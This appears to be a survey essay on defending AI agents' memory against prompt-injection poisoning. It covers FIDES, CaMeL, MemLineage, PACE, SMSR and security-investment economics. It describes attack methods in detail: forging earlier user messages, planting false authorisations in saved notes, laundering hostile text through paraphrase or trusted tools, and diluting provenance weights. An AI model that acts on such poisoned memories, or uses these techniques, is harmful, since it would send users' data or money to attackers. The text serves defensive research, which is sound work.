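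However, a possible attack route may be closed in practice. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) measured a single agent's exposure before and after a redesign that hides each risky tool, such as the one for sending email, until the task requires it and a trusted step has authorised its use. They ran 182 simulated tasks with a worst-case agent, programmed to obey any injected instruction whose tool it could see. The average number of risky tools visible at each step fell from 26 to 0.18, and the total weighted by severity fell from 95 to 0.34. The agent still completed every task, and the share of injections that succeeded fell from 100% to zero.

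This is good evidence against a fixed link between capability and exposure, at least for tools in a controlled benchmark. It doesn't apply directly to memory, which Iyer and Babu didn't count. Their guarantee also fails if untrusted content can forge an authorisation. Memory could allow such a forgery if it saved a stranger's claim that "the user has confirmed this recipient" as an established fact.

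### When two situations look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that an autonomous agent can't always learn from honest content and reject the rest. Their claim counters the obvious objection to the shared-path argument, which is that the agent should do this.

One of their examples is an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command to detect, and the right response depends on whether the department head really did approve the refund. They argue informally that an attacker can always supply a false detail that would make the action appropriate if it were true. The detail may be who sent the request, who authorised it, or a reason to act, such as an important client who is about to leave. A defender who rejects every claim of this kind will sometimes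 reject a true one.

They then prove a theorem about the part of this that mathematics can capture. It uses the following terms:

- *w* is a state of the world, including facts the agent can't observe.
- ok(*w*, *a*) is 1 if action *a* is appropriate in state *w*, and 0 if it isn't.
- *V* is the set of checks available to the agent, together with the budget for running them.
- *O*(*w*) is everything the agent has to go on in state *w* after running those checks. It includes verified evidence, unverified claims, the interaction history and the contents of memory.
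- π(*o*, *a*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* when it observes *o*. The function π is the agent's policy.

Suppose there are two states, *w*⁺ and *w*⁻, such that the action is appropriate in *w*⁺ and inappropriate in *w*⁻. An attacker can produce the unverified claims in *w*⁻ by changing only inputs under the attacker's control, and nothing the agent has verified rules them out. Suppose also that the agent observes exactly the same thing in both states, so *O*(*w*⁺) = *O*(*w*⁻). Then for every possible policy:

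π(*O*(*w*⁻), *a*) + [1 − π(*O*(*w*⁺), *a*)] = 1

The first term is the probability of carrying out the attack. The term in brackets is the probability of blocking the legitimate action.

To prove this, let *o* be the shared observation. The policy depends only on what the agent observes, so the agent acts with the same probability, *p* = π(*o*, *a*), in both states. It fails with probability *p* in the malicious state and 1 − *p* in the legitimate one, so the two failure probabilities add up to 1.

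At least one of the two failure probabilities is therefore 1/2 or more. An agent that always responds to the same observation in the same way is certain to fail in one of the two states. As a corollary, if every available set of checks leaves at least one such pair of states for some action, the bound applies whichever set the developer chooses.

The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent reaches its decision, so it also applies to more intelligent models. Greater intelligence could help only by getting the agent more evidence, which would make the two observations different.

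### Applying the theorem to memory

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian focus mainly on actions such as sending an email. The theorem can also cover writing to memory if we treat "save this note" as the action, though they don't apply it this way.

The supplier's email about invoices could arise in either state. In the legitimate state, the user has agreed by phone that the supplier should receive copies of outgoing invoices, and the email mentions the arrangement. In the malicious state, an attacker has taken over the supplier's mailbox and invented the arrangement. In both states, the text is the same, the sender's address passes the same checks, and the agent has no record of a phone call. If the agent saves such notes with probability 0.3, it will store the false arrangement 30% of the time and lose the genuine one 70% of the time. Lowering the probability to 0.1 changes these rates to 10% and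 90%.

The 30% is a write rate, not an end-to-end success rate. The two errors may also differ greatly in how much harm they do. The theorem treats them as equal only in that it adds their probabilities.

Memory can also create an indistinguishable pair where none existed. Suppose the user tells the agent directly to send copies of invoices to a certain address, or a stranger claims by email that the user wants this. The agent can tell these cases apart when they happen. But if the write function reduces both to the same short note with no source, the agent can't tell them apart three weeks later, and the theorem applies to its decision to send the invoice. The developer caused this ambiguity by discarding the source. Recording each memory's source, or provenance, would preserve the difference.

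### How far the theorem reaches

The proof is sound, so the case for unavoidable exploitability depends on whether indistinguishable pairs exist in practice. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say the theorem doesn't show that exploitability is unavoidable in every deployment. Whether it is depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can control and which standard of appropriateness applies. If a trusted verifier correctly tells the agent whether the action is appropriate, the observations differ and the theorem no longer applies to that pair. In the invoice example, the agent could ask the user.

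They nevertheless expect such ambiguity to become more common as agents become more autonomous. They argue that an attacker can invent an unlimited variety of contexts, while each method of verification covers only some of them. An agent that stopped to ask the user about everything would not be very autonomous. But a single rule can cover all of these contexts if it restricts the action itself, whatever context the attacker invents. If only the user can set where invoices go, no email can get that note saved, however inventive it is. The drawback is that the user has to tell the agent about the arrangement made by phone.

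Their experiments show how easily an attacker can make an assistant misjudge a situation. One model wrote emails intended to make an email assistant, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, send a message that its user hadn't authorised, and revised them after each failure. This adaptive attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. The best emails also worked on three other models without further revision, in 63% to 93% of cases. Emails that gave only reasons to act, without forged permission, rarely succeeded against Sonnet 4.6.

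Those results don't establish how common truly indistinguishable situations are. The assistant could send email but had no tool for checking whether the user had written the quoted message. With access to the user's sent mail, it could have checked many of the forgeries. Some other failures became much rarer when one sentence was added to the user's instructions. In 100 scenarios, an email thread combined a task the user had authorised with an outgoing message the user hadn't. GPT-5.4 sent the unauthorised message in 34% of them, but in none when the instructions also said that external communication needed sign-off. The same sentence reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%, and both models still completed nearly all of the authorised tasks.

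The paper's remaining tests support different conclusions. Classifiers that examined only the email performed near chance at spotting false claims of authority, but a history of legitimate requests made models less likely to carry out requests that went beyond what the user had delegated. None of the experiments tested whether an agent would save a poisoned memory.

A bound on one pair of states is also very different from a bound on overall performance. Suppose an agent's write function receives 1,000 claims, of which 950 are true and useful and 50 are planted. The agent's checks correctly settle all but 20, which look identical. Of those, 19 are true and one is planted.

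If the agent refuses all 20 claims, it keeps 931 of the 950 useful ones (98%) and its write rate is zero. If it accepts all 20, it keeps every useful claim but also stores one of the 50 planted ones, a write rate of 2%. An attacker who learns which kind of claim gets through will soon make all 50 planted claims look like that, which will raise the accepting agent's write rate to 100% and leave the refusing agent's results unchanged.

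Suppose the checks are much worse, and half of the useful claims look the same as planted ones. Refusing everything doubtful still keeps the poison out, but the user now loses 475 of 950 useful memories. The theorem holds in both cases. It shows that if indistinguishable pairs exist, no memory can keep everything useful and admit no poison, but it doesn't determine whether the best achievable memory keeps 98% of what is useful or only 50%.

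Whether useful memory must be exploitable depends largely on what the agent is supposed to remember. Users can state their own preferences, so an agent loses little by refusing to learn them from strangers. But other information, such as a supplier's new opening hours or a fix for a software error posted on a forum, can only come from outside sources, and the agent may have no way to check it before deciding whether to save it.

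## The case that memory can be useful and safe by design

People who think developers can make memory safe accept that strangers' text will get into it. They mainly argue that a memory can inform an agent without authorising it to do anything. The agent may store the note about copying invoices to a certain address, retrieve it and mention it to the user, but the software around the model won't send any invoice on the basis of that note. Similarly, a firm's clerk reads every letter, whoever sent it, but doesn't pay a bill just because a letter says the director approved it.

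This doesn't contradict Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem. An agent that can't tell a genuine situation from a false one can decline to act until someone with authority confirms, while still using the memory for other purposes. The software therefore has to identify which memories carry authority, and the guarantees below depend on how reliably it does so.

### Labels for secrecy and labels for trust

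The idea is much older than language models. In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a lattice model of information flow. Every piece of data gets a label, the labels have an order, and information may flow only one way along it, for instance from public to secret. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both, so combining a public file with a secret one gives a secret file.

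A year later Kenneth Biba, at the MITRE Corporation, wrote similar rules for integrity, meaning how far a system can trust its data. A trusted process may not read less trusted data, and a less trusted process may not write to more trusted data.

Biba's rules, applied strictly, would stop an email assistant from reading email. Recent systems instead let the agent read email, but lower the trust label on whatever the agent then produces. This is information-flow control, which labels data by source, passes the labels on to anything derived from that data, and restricts actions based on the labels.

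Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system of this kind called FIDES. In its simplest form it has two integrity labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and the join works like this:

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

One untrusted input is enough to make the result untrusted. Here is what happens to the invoice email if the labels also survive in memory:

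| Step | What goes in | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary of the mail | The user's words (T) | T |
| The agent reads the supplier's email | Request (T), email (U) | U |
| The write function saves the note about invoices | Context (U) | U |
| Three weeks later, the user asks the agent to bill a customer | The user's words (T) | T |
| Retrieval adds the note to the context | Request (T), note (U) | U |
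| The model proposes an email with a copy to the attacker | Context (U) | U |

FIDES allows a consequential tool call only if its label is T, so it blocks the email. The block doesn't depend on detecting anything suspicious in the note, so rewording the note doesn't help the attacker.

The software has also blocked the real invoice. The note was in the model's context when it proposed the call, so every part of the call is untrusted, including the customer's address. FIDES reduces this problem by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's context. The main model gets a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool or to a second model that has no tools. Its decisions remain trusted because it never processes the text. The developer can then require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the body of the message.

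Sometimes the main model needs information about the untrusted text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. The second model can answer yes or no, and the developer can decide that one bit of influence from the text is acceptable.

FIDES also labels secrecy, where a document's label can be the set of people allowed to read it and the join of two labels is their intersection. If the user, the customer and an accountant may read one document, but only the user and the customer may read another, only the user and the customer may read a summary of both. This rule would also have blocked the attacker's copy of the invoice, since the attacker isn't an authorised reader.

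CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published two months before FIDES, divides the work similarly. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a privileged model plans the task from the user's request alone, and a quarantined model without tools processes the untrusted data. An interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. The privileged model writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that the language's dynamic typing and exceptions still hinder strong guarantees about information flow.

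Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that data labelled secret can't flow directly to a place the attacker can observe. The attacker may still infer something from which tools the agent calls. The proof also relies on correct labels, and in the threat model, the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are all trusted.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with injected instructions. An ordinary agent running on GPT-4o let through 152 attacks. With FIDES's policy checks on, none succeeded after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. However, they had labelled every data field used by any of the benchmark's attacks as untrusted, so their labels couldn't miss an attack, whereas a developer labelling a real inbox has no list of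 attacks to work from.

The checks substantially reduced usefulness, measured as the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. In banking, the ordinary agent completed 98.8% of tasks without checks and 37.5% with them, while FIDES completed 52.5% with checks. In the Slack tasks, the ordinary agent fell from 93.3% to 20% with checks, while FIDES completed 47.6% with them. Hiding untrusted text therefore recovered some of this loss. Part of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o mishandling the placeholders, and the reasoning model o1 did better.

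### What a signature leaves out

These tests covered single sessions. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, point out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of a run. Unless the store keeps them, the agent will again retrieve the note about invoices without its source. Costa and colleagues' formal model doesn't require this loss, since it already labels whatever a tool writes to a data store.

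Cryptographically signing every memory entry would stop anyone without the right key from adding or altering one, but it would not stop the invoice attack, because the agent itself wrote the poisoned note and the signature is valid. The signature doesn't show whether the agent took the content from the user or copied it from a hostile email.

Ouyang and Hou tested signatures alone against three scripted attacks. Signatures stopped an outsider who inserted entries without a registered key. They failed when poisoned content arrived through a legitimate write path, and again when the agent summarised a hostile source and signed the summary itself.

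MemLineage therefore records each entry's ancestry as well as its signature. When the agent writes an entry, the system lists the memories and documents that were in the context as its possible parents. It gives each parent a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly that parent influenced the new entry. Trust runs from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number means less trust, and the new entry *c* gets the worst level among its strong parents:

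trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *p* is a parent of *c* and *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ }

Here *w*(*p*, *c*) is the weight and τ is a threshold the developer chooses. Before a sensitive action, the software checks the memories the action is based on and blocks it if any of them descends from an untrusted source. The agent can still use those memories to answer questions.

Under this rule, if a chain of entries starts with an untrusted one and every link has a weight above τ, then the last entry is untrusted too. Each such link passes on at least the parent entry's level, so the label can't disappear along the way. This theorem holds over any number of sessions.

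The untrusted label persists only if the weight of every link is above the threshold τ. Suppose a model estimates the weights and becomes less confident with each rewriting, so that successive links get 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With τ = 0.3, the label survives four rewritings and disappears at the fifth, because MemLineage treats an entry as trusted by default when no parent is above the threshold. An attacker who can get a page summarised often enough, or manipulate the weighing model into giving low scores, ends up with a memory that MemLineage treats as trusted.

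In Ouyang and Hou's own tests, an attack succeeded against the default configuration under each of three conditions: when the agent failed to declare the untrusted parent, when the parent's weight was diluted to 0.2, and after five rewritings. Stricter settings closed all three gaps. However, one of them, which refuses sensitive actions based on memories without parents, also blocked a legitimate instruction that had no parents because the user had entered it directly.

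The developer can avoid estimating weights by giving every parent a weight of 1. The label is then never lost as long as the system knows the parents, but if the context contains a single email from a stranger, everything the agent saves from that session is labeled untrusted, including what the user said.

MemLineage blocked all three scripted attacks, but these were deterministic checks of the mechanism. The tests on live models were small. In a two-session task, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage. The 95% confidence interval for the rate with MemLineage extends to 16%.

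In the most encouraging result, Ouyang and Hou compared how many of 13 legitimate actions two rules allowed when the context mixed trusted and untrusted material. Treating the whole context as untrusted allowed none. Checking each of an action's arguments separately allowed 9, sometimes by replacing an attacker's value with one from a trusted bill, and still kept out all 13 of the attacker's values.

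### Authority that depends on origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that authority should not be based on estimated ancestry because an attacker can manipulate the estimate. Louck calls this laundering and describes three ways to do it. The agent can paraphrase hostile text, a trusted tool can repeat text the attacker supplied, or the attacker can plant several entries that appear to confirm each other.

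In Louck's design, a monitor outside the model records which channel content came through and sets the content's authority when it arrives. Content from the user or an authenticated tool may support an action. The agent's own notes may inform its decisions but not support an action, and outside content has no authority. Anything derived from outside content also has none, however the agent rewrites it. A tool's output counts as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and everything passed into it was trusted.

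Outside information can still lead to an action in either of two ways. Two independent trusted parties, such as a company's supplier register and its bank, can confirm the value. Two services from the same vendor count as one party. Requiring two parties resembles separation of duty, which David Clark and David Wilson brought from commercial practice into computer security in 1987. Alternatively, the user can approve the specific action with a single-use authorisation that covers the tool, the value and the amount, so an attacker can't change the payee afterwards.

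Louck checked the design with TLC, a program that explores every state a formal model can reach. The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming parties. TLC explored its 3,270 reachable states and found none in which an item from an untrusted origin authorised a consequential action without the required confirmation or approval. Louck extends the result to larger systems with an invariant, a property that each possible step preserves. TLC checked the steps, but Louck argues by hand that they work for any number of memories and sessions.

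The guarantee holds only if the monitor labels every origin correctly and the attacker can't control the user's approvals or compromise two independent trusted parties. When Louck simulated two such compromises, the attack succeeded in 67% of runs.

Correct labelling is difficult because an approved source can contain untrusted text. For example, a developer might approve a customer database in which one field stores whatever visitors typed into a web form. Even a trusted query to that database can then return text written by an attacker.

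The software must also identify which memory supplied the value in a proposed action. Louck acknowledges that an agent could assemble a bank account number from several fragments in its context, and that one of the studies traced values by matching text, which a determined attacker could evade.

Across eight models, the attacker's action went ahead in 84% of undefended runs when the poison was direct and in 68% when it was laundered. With origin-bound authority, it went ahead in none of 192 runs for direct poison or for any of the three kinds of laundering. Louck also replayed four published attacks, which succeeded in 38.2% of undefended runs and in none of 1,152 defended ones.

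Louck also reports a 68% laundering rate for defences in the style of CaMeL and FIDES, but this shouldn't count as a test of those systems, because the stand-in rule treated all retrieved memory as clean and was bound to fail. The lineage results are more informative. A lineage rule that trusted entries of uncertain ancestry let through 78% of attacks that used paraphrase. A rule that distrusted such entries stopped all of these attacks, but it still let through 74% of attacks made through a trusted tool and blocked every legitimate action whose ancestry was uncertain.

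The agent carried out 100% of legitimate actions that trusted parties had confirmed. Without the confirmation route, task completion fell from 96% to 77%. When an action depended on outside information that nobody had confirmed, the agent always had to ask the user. Louck doesn't know how often this would happen in real use, and the design's usefulness depends on it. An assistant that asks once a week is fine, but people who have to approve requests all day stop reading them.

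### Authority from the current request

A stricter option is to give memory no authority. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives an agent's permissions only from the user's authenticated request. Each permission, or capability, limits the purpose, resources, arguments and budget, and it expires. Text from a memory, a web page or the model itself can't create or widen a permission. Just before each tool call, the software checks the call's effects against the permissions. It also looks for recorded paths by which untrusted or secret data could reach a harmful effect, and cuts them.

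This is very effective against the invoice attack. The user asked the agent to bill a customer, so the permission covers that customer but not the copy to the attacker. The software doesn't need to know where the note came from.

The same strictness also restricts genuine memories. Suppose the user said last month that the accountant should get a copy of every invoice, but today's request mentions only the customer. Louck's design would let the stored preference support sending the accountant a copy, because the preference came from the user. Under PACE, the preference can't add the accountant unless today's request already allows for it. Memory is less useful if the agent needs fresh permission for each standing instruction.

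Li and colleagues prove that when the checker in a version they call PACE-C accepts a cut, no recorded path remains from an untrusted or protected source to the unsafe effect. They also prove that when the checker accepts a call's effects, a valid permission covers each of them. The proofs assume that permissions come only from authenticated requests, that the developer's descriptions of the tools cover their real effects, and that the software can intervene in time. The guarantees exclude tools with undeclared side effects and some flows in which the model has reworded the data.

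All the experiments used another version, PACE-P, which can restore a blocked call if the permissions cover it. It can also repair a call without checking the result again. The proof about paths therefore doesn't generally apply to the version tested.

Those results are still good. On AgentDojo, in the worst attack category for each of three models, PACE-P reduced attack success from 48% to 0%, from 99.8% to 5.1%, and from 100% to 8.1%. Usefulness, as measured by each benchmark, fell by at most three percentage points across all eight full benchmarks. An adaptive attack succeeded in none of 30 cases, compared with 21 of 30 without the defence.

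A smaller study of the components gave less favorable results. On one benchmark, the full system reduced task completion from 66.7% to 33.3%. On AgentDojo, cutting paths without checking permissions reduced completion from 76.8% to 13.6%. Most of the security came from the permission check, so tracing the data may matter less than limiting what the request allows.

Li and colleagues also ran CaMeL on AgentDojo. Its attack success rate in the worst category was 0.3% on one model but 28% and 36% on the others. The higher figures are hard to reconcile with the statement in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that CaMeL eliminates nearly all attacks on that benchmark. The difference may come from the models, the implementation or the use of the worst category. A design's formal guarantee doesn't automatically apply to someone else's installation of it.

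### Why the check belongs at the action

MemLineage, Louck's design and PACE all let poisoned text into the store and intervene when the agent tries to act. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) provides some evidence for this choice. Leong planted a false compliance rule in a document collection, let agents save it, and checked in a later session whether they sent a sensitive document to the attacker.

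Removing the memory recall tool reduced the attack's success rate to 0% for eight of nine open-weight models. But three other models found the rule again in the original document collection and followed it in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs. Securing the memory doesn't help if the same text can reach the model by another route. A check on the outgoing email applies however the text got there.

A developer also cannot rely on the model not to act on a stored instruction. Three models that had saved the rule sent nothing to the attacker in 40 runs each when the user asked for a draft. When the user supplied the content and asked for it to be sent, the same models leaked the document in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively.

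### When the harm is a wrong answer

Checking an agent's actions does not stop it from giving false answers. Louck states that untrusted memories can still bias what the agent tells the user, and that this bias remained high in the experiments. Suppose the user asks for a supplier's bank details, the agent gives the attacker's account number from memory, and the user types it into a payment request. The number now comes from the user, the most trusted origin. Showing where the memory came from would help if the user checked that information.

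*SMSR* (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval; Sharma, 2026) addresses answers directly. Sharma proves that no filter based only on the content of memories can give a worst-case guarantee, so SMSR relies on signatures and numbers.

A server signs each entry that is added to memory through the approved path, using a secret key to compute a code from the entry's content, session and time. Retrieval ignores entries without a valid code, so an attacker who has got into the database but doesn't have the key can't plant entries that will be retrieved. In 15 scenarios about an invented company's policies, planted entries had an influence rate of 93% to 100% without a defence and 0% with signing.

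If the attacker is an ordinary user, or plants text that the agent saves, the poisoned entry gets a valid signature. With signing alone, the influence rate for these entries was still 93% to 100%. SMSR's other component is for them:

1. Retrieve the 20 signed memories most relevant to the question.
2. Pick 5 of them at random and have the model answer from those 5.
3. Do this 5 times, with a fresh random sample each time.
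4. Have a judge model label each answer correct, malicious or neither.
5. Return an answer that has the most common label.

An ordinary agent that takes the five best matches will probably retrieve an entry written to match the question. Random sampling removes that advantage, because the best match among the 20 is no more likely to be picked than the worst.

If one of the 20 is poisoned, a sample of 5 misses it with probability 15/20 = 0.75 and contains it with probability *q* = 0.25. Sharma assumes the worst, that every sample containing poison produces the attacker's answer. The attacker then needs at least 3 contaminated samples out of 5:

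δ = 10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵

For *q* = 0.25, the chances of exactly 3, 4 and 5 contaminated samples are 0.088, 0.015 and 0.001, which add up to about 0.104. With two poisoned entries, the probability that a sample contains neither is (15/20) × (14/19) = 0.553, and with three, the probability that it contains none is 0.553 × (13/18) = 0.399.

| Poisoned entries among the 20 | Chance that a sample contains poison | Upper bound on attack success |
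|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 45% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 60% | 68.4% |

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned entries grows. To keep the bound at 10% or less, the system needs 21 candidates for one poisoned entry, 39 for two and 57 for three. Sharma suggests limiting how much each user can write and rejecting near-duplicates, which would make it harder to plant several entries. But one poisoned note could spread to new ones, multiplying the poisoned entries without further action by the attacker.

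In a store of 20 genuine memories, one poisoned entry had an influence rate of 8.0% over 450 trials, below the bound. In a store of 10, the candidate pool was smaller, and one poisoned entry succeeded in 37.8% of trials, two in 80.0% and three in 92.7%. Sharma also let the agent write the poisoned entry itself during an ordinary interaction. The entry reached the candidate pool in every attempt, and end-to-end success fell from 65.3% to 5.3% over 150 trials.

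Usefulness, measured as the share of clean questions answered correctly, was 90% with no defence or with signing alone, and 85% with both components. Sharma ran 80 trials over four configurations, so if they were evenly divided, the five-point drop is one question. Each question takes 10 model calls, compared with one for an undefended agent. Another drawback is that replacing the secret key, which Sharma recommends every 30 to 90 days, invalidates all earlier memories.

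### Who knows the right answer?

SMSR needs a judge because counting identical answers favors the attacker. The attacker's answer tends to be worded the same way each time ("the limit is $50,000"), while honest answers such as "I don't know" vary in wording and split the vote. In one run of the 15 scenarios, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when the system counted identical strings and 13.3% when it counted the judge's labels for the same answers.

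But the judge has to label answers correct or malicious, and it's hard to see how it could. The company is invented, so no model knows its spending limit from training. In the experiments, each scenario specified both the right answer and the attacker's, but a deployed agent has neither. If it already had the right answer, it wouldn't need to consult its memory.

If "malicious" is the most common label, SMSR also returns an answer that its own judge has just labelled malicious. A system with such a judge could withhold those answers without sampling or voting. The measured 8.0% and 5.3% therefore show how well the vote works with a judge that can recognise the attack, not how SMSR would perform on a question whose answer nobody has supplied.

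The proof also has a smaller gap because it assumes that the attacker needs three of the five answers. With three possible labels, two answers could be malicious, two correct and one neither. If such ties went to the attacker, the bound for one poisoned entry would rise from 10% to 37%, which is the chance that at least two samples are contaminated.

One change would fix both problems, though Sharma doesn't test it. The judge could group answers that mean the same thing, without deciding which is right, and the agent could answer only if at least three of the five answers agree. The attacker would again need three contaminated samples, so the 10% bound would hold as long as clean samples never produce the attacker's answer.

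But if only one of the 20 candidates contains the right answer, that candidate also has about a 10% chance of appearing in three or more samples. The repaired system would work for facts that many memories repeat, such as the name of the user's employer. If the user had mentioned an allergy only once, the agent would usually reply that it didn't know.

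## The case for choosing how much risk to accept

Protecting an agent's memory against poisoning can make it less useful, for example if the agent can't recall an allergy its user mentioned only once. Security economics treats this as an ordinary trade-off. Protection costs money, removes useful memories and tries the user's patience, and at some point the drawbacks of adding a little more outweigh the harm it prevents. The aim is to find the best balance for a given use, which usually means accepting some risk.

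The invented designs on the Pareto frontier show that the right choice depends on what the agent is used for. Moving from design D to E gains 10 points of recall but adds 20 points of attack success, so it makes sense only if one point of attack success does less harm than half a point of recall does good. Moving from D to A removes 5 points of attack success but loses 25 points of recall, so it makes sense only if one point of attack success does more harm than five points of recall do good. An assistant that remembers recipes could reasonably use E, while one that pays suppliers might need A.

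### How much protection to buy

The standard model of this purchase dates from 2002, when Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. A breach would cost the firm *L*, and its probability is *v* if the firm spends nothing more. Spending *z* lowers the probability to *S*(*z*, *v*), with diminishing returns. The firm then maximises its expected net benefit:

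[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

At the best level of spending, the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Suppose a company has a 50% chance of losing $1 million to a poisoned memory, an expected loss of $500,000. Spending *z* dollars lowers the probability to 0.5/(1 + 0.00001*z*). The company's total expected cost is then 500,000/(1 + 0.00001*z*) + *z*, which is lowest when (1 + 0.00001*z*)² = 5, or *z* ≈ $123,600.

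| Spending | Breach probability | Expected loss | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $50,000 | 33% | $333,300 | $383,300 |
| $123,600 | 22% | $223,600 | $347,200 |
| $300,000 | 12.5% | $125,000 | $425,000 |
| $4,900,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $4,910,000 |

The company does best to lower the chance of a breach to 22% and stop there. Lowering it to 1% would cost almost ten times what the company originally expected to lose.

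In this example, the best amount to spend is about 25% of the expected loss. For the two families of breach functions that Gordon and Loeb studied, it never exceeds 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37%.

They also found that the most vulnerable information isn't always the best place to spend. In one of their families, *S*(*z*, *v*) = *v*^(α*z*+1), where α measures how productive spending is. With α = 0.00001 and a potential loss of $1 million, the first dollar reduces the expected loss by $3.47 if the initial breach probability is 50%, but by only 49 cents if it is 95% and 78 cents if it is 2%. Later dollars save less, so the company should spend nothing at 95% or 2%. If a memory feature saves notes from any web page and is as exposed as the 95% case, removing the feature may be better than defending it, though the model doesn't include that option.

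The 37% limit doesn't hold for every function that meets Gordon and Loeb's conditions, a question they had left open. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), Willemson constructed functions that meet all the conditions but for which the optimal investment is close to 50% of the expected loss. After relaxing one technical condition, Willemson got arbitrarily close to 100%, which happens when each dollar reduces the risk almost as much as the one before, until the threat is gone. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, acknowledges that the limit doesn't always hold but adds that mathematicians have extended it to a large class of functions.

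Defences for memory may fall outside that class. Provenance labels block the invoice attack if they survive every step, but do little good if the system loses them at any one. Suppose a $450,000 redesign would remove an expected loss of $500,000, and half the redesign would achieve nothing. The company should pay for the whole redesign, even though it costs 90% of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* advises organisations to spend no more than about a third of the expected harm on controlling agents' actions, which in this example would rule out the only defence that works.

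### When to trust a memory that nobody has checked

The same reasoning applies to a single memory. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem implies that an agent will have to treat some true and poisoned memories alike if it can't tell them apart. Let *q* be the poisoned share of such a group. Trusting a true memory gains *B*, trusting a poisoned one costs *H*, and ignoring the memory gains and costs nothing. The expected value of trusting is:

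(1 − *q*)*B* − *qH*

This is positive only while *q* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

Suppose an agent has 20 notes about suppliers' opening hours, of which 19 are true and one is planted, so *q* is 5%. A true note saves the user $10, and a false one causes a wasted trip that costs $40. The threshold is 10/50, or 20%, which is above *q*, so the agent should trust the notes. Now suppose the notes are about changes to suppliers' bank details, again with one in 20 planted. A true note saves the user a $50 late fee, and a false one costs $9,950. The threshold falls to 50/10,000, or 0.5%, which is below *q*, so the agent shouldn't trust the notes.

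The agent could also ask the user to phone the supplier. If a call costs $5 of the user's time and always reveals the truth, the expected values per note are:

| | Trust it | Ignore it | Phone first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | $7.50 | $0 | $4.50 |
| Bank details | −$450 | $0 | $42.50 |

The bank details are worth checking, but a developer who sets one level of trust for the whole memory will either leave them unchecked or waste time checking the opening hours too.

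The weakness of this rule is that the attacker can change *q*. Four more planted notes about opening hours bring the planted total to 5 out of 24, or 21%, which is above the threshold. Trusting all 24 has a net value of −$10, compared with $150 for the original 20. If the developer notices and makes the agent ignore such notes, the user also loses the 19 true ones, and the attacker has made the memory useless without deceiving the agent.

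A more patient attacker would stop at four planted notes. The poisoned share would then be 17%, so the agent should still trust the notes, but their net value would have fallen to $30. The rule only ensures that trusting the memory is better on average than ignoring it, and the attacker can take most of the difference. The rule also requires an estimate of *q*, and somebody has to phone a sample of the suppliers to get one, because the true and planted notes look the same.

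### Charging memories for the harm they might do

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, built a memory system that makes this kind of comparison automatically. It runs on small devices such as robots, which have little room for memories, so it has to choose which ones to keep. It gives each entry a score:

score = (value − λ × harm) / size in bytes

The value estimate combines how likely the agent is to retrieve the entry, how much the entry helps, and how compactly it summarises the original experience. The harm estimate adds two risks. One is that the entry is too specific to an earlier task and will mislead the agent on a different one. The other is doubtful provenance, which depends on the entry's source, how far it has reinforced itself across sessions, and how much it resembles an injected instruction. The developer chooses the weight λ.

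The researchers submitted four poisoned entries per run for storage and measured how often the attack succeeded on the requests it targeted. These figures therefore don't show whether an agent would have written such entries itself. Usefulness is the share of benchmark tasks the agent got right.

| Memory policy | Tasks right | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, retrieve the newest first | 52.8% | 75% |
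| Keep everything, search all of it | 62.1% | 100% |
| Score by value alone (λ = 0) | 55.7% | 79% |
| Full score (λ = 1) | 60.5% | 0% |
| Full score without the provenance risk | 60.4% | 75% |

Scoring by value alone kept poisoned entries because attackers write them to look helpful on the targeted requests. The system's method of estimating helpfulness may make this worse. It has no correct answers to compare with, so it checks whether the agent's answers agree with one another when the entry is in the context, and an entry that reliably produces the same wrong answer could score well.

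Attack success reached zero and accuracy peaked when λ, the weight on harm, was around 1. Up to that point, the developer had no trade-off to make, because penalizing harm improved both measures. Accuracy declined only when λ rose above 4 and the system began to discard useful memories. The provenance risk accounted for nearly all of the security and did not visibly reduce accuracy, although results varied by about 10 points between runs, enough to hide a small reduction.

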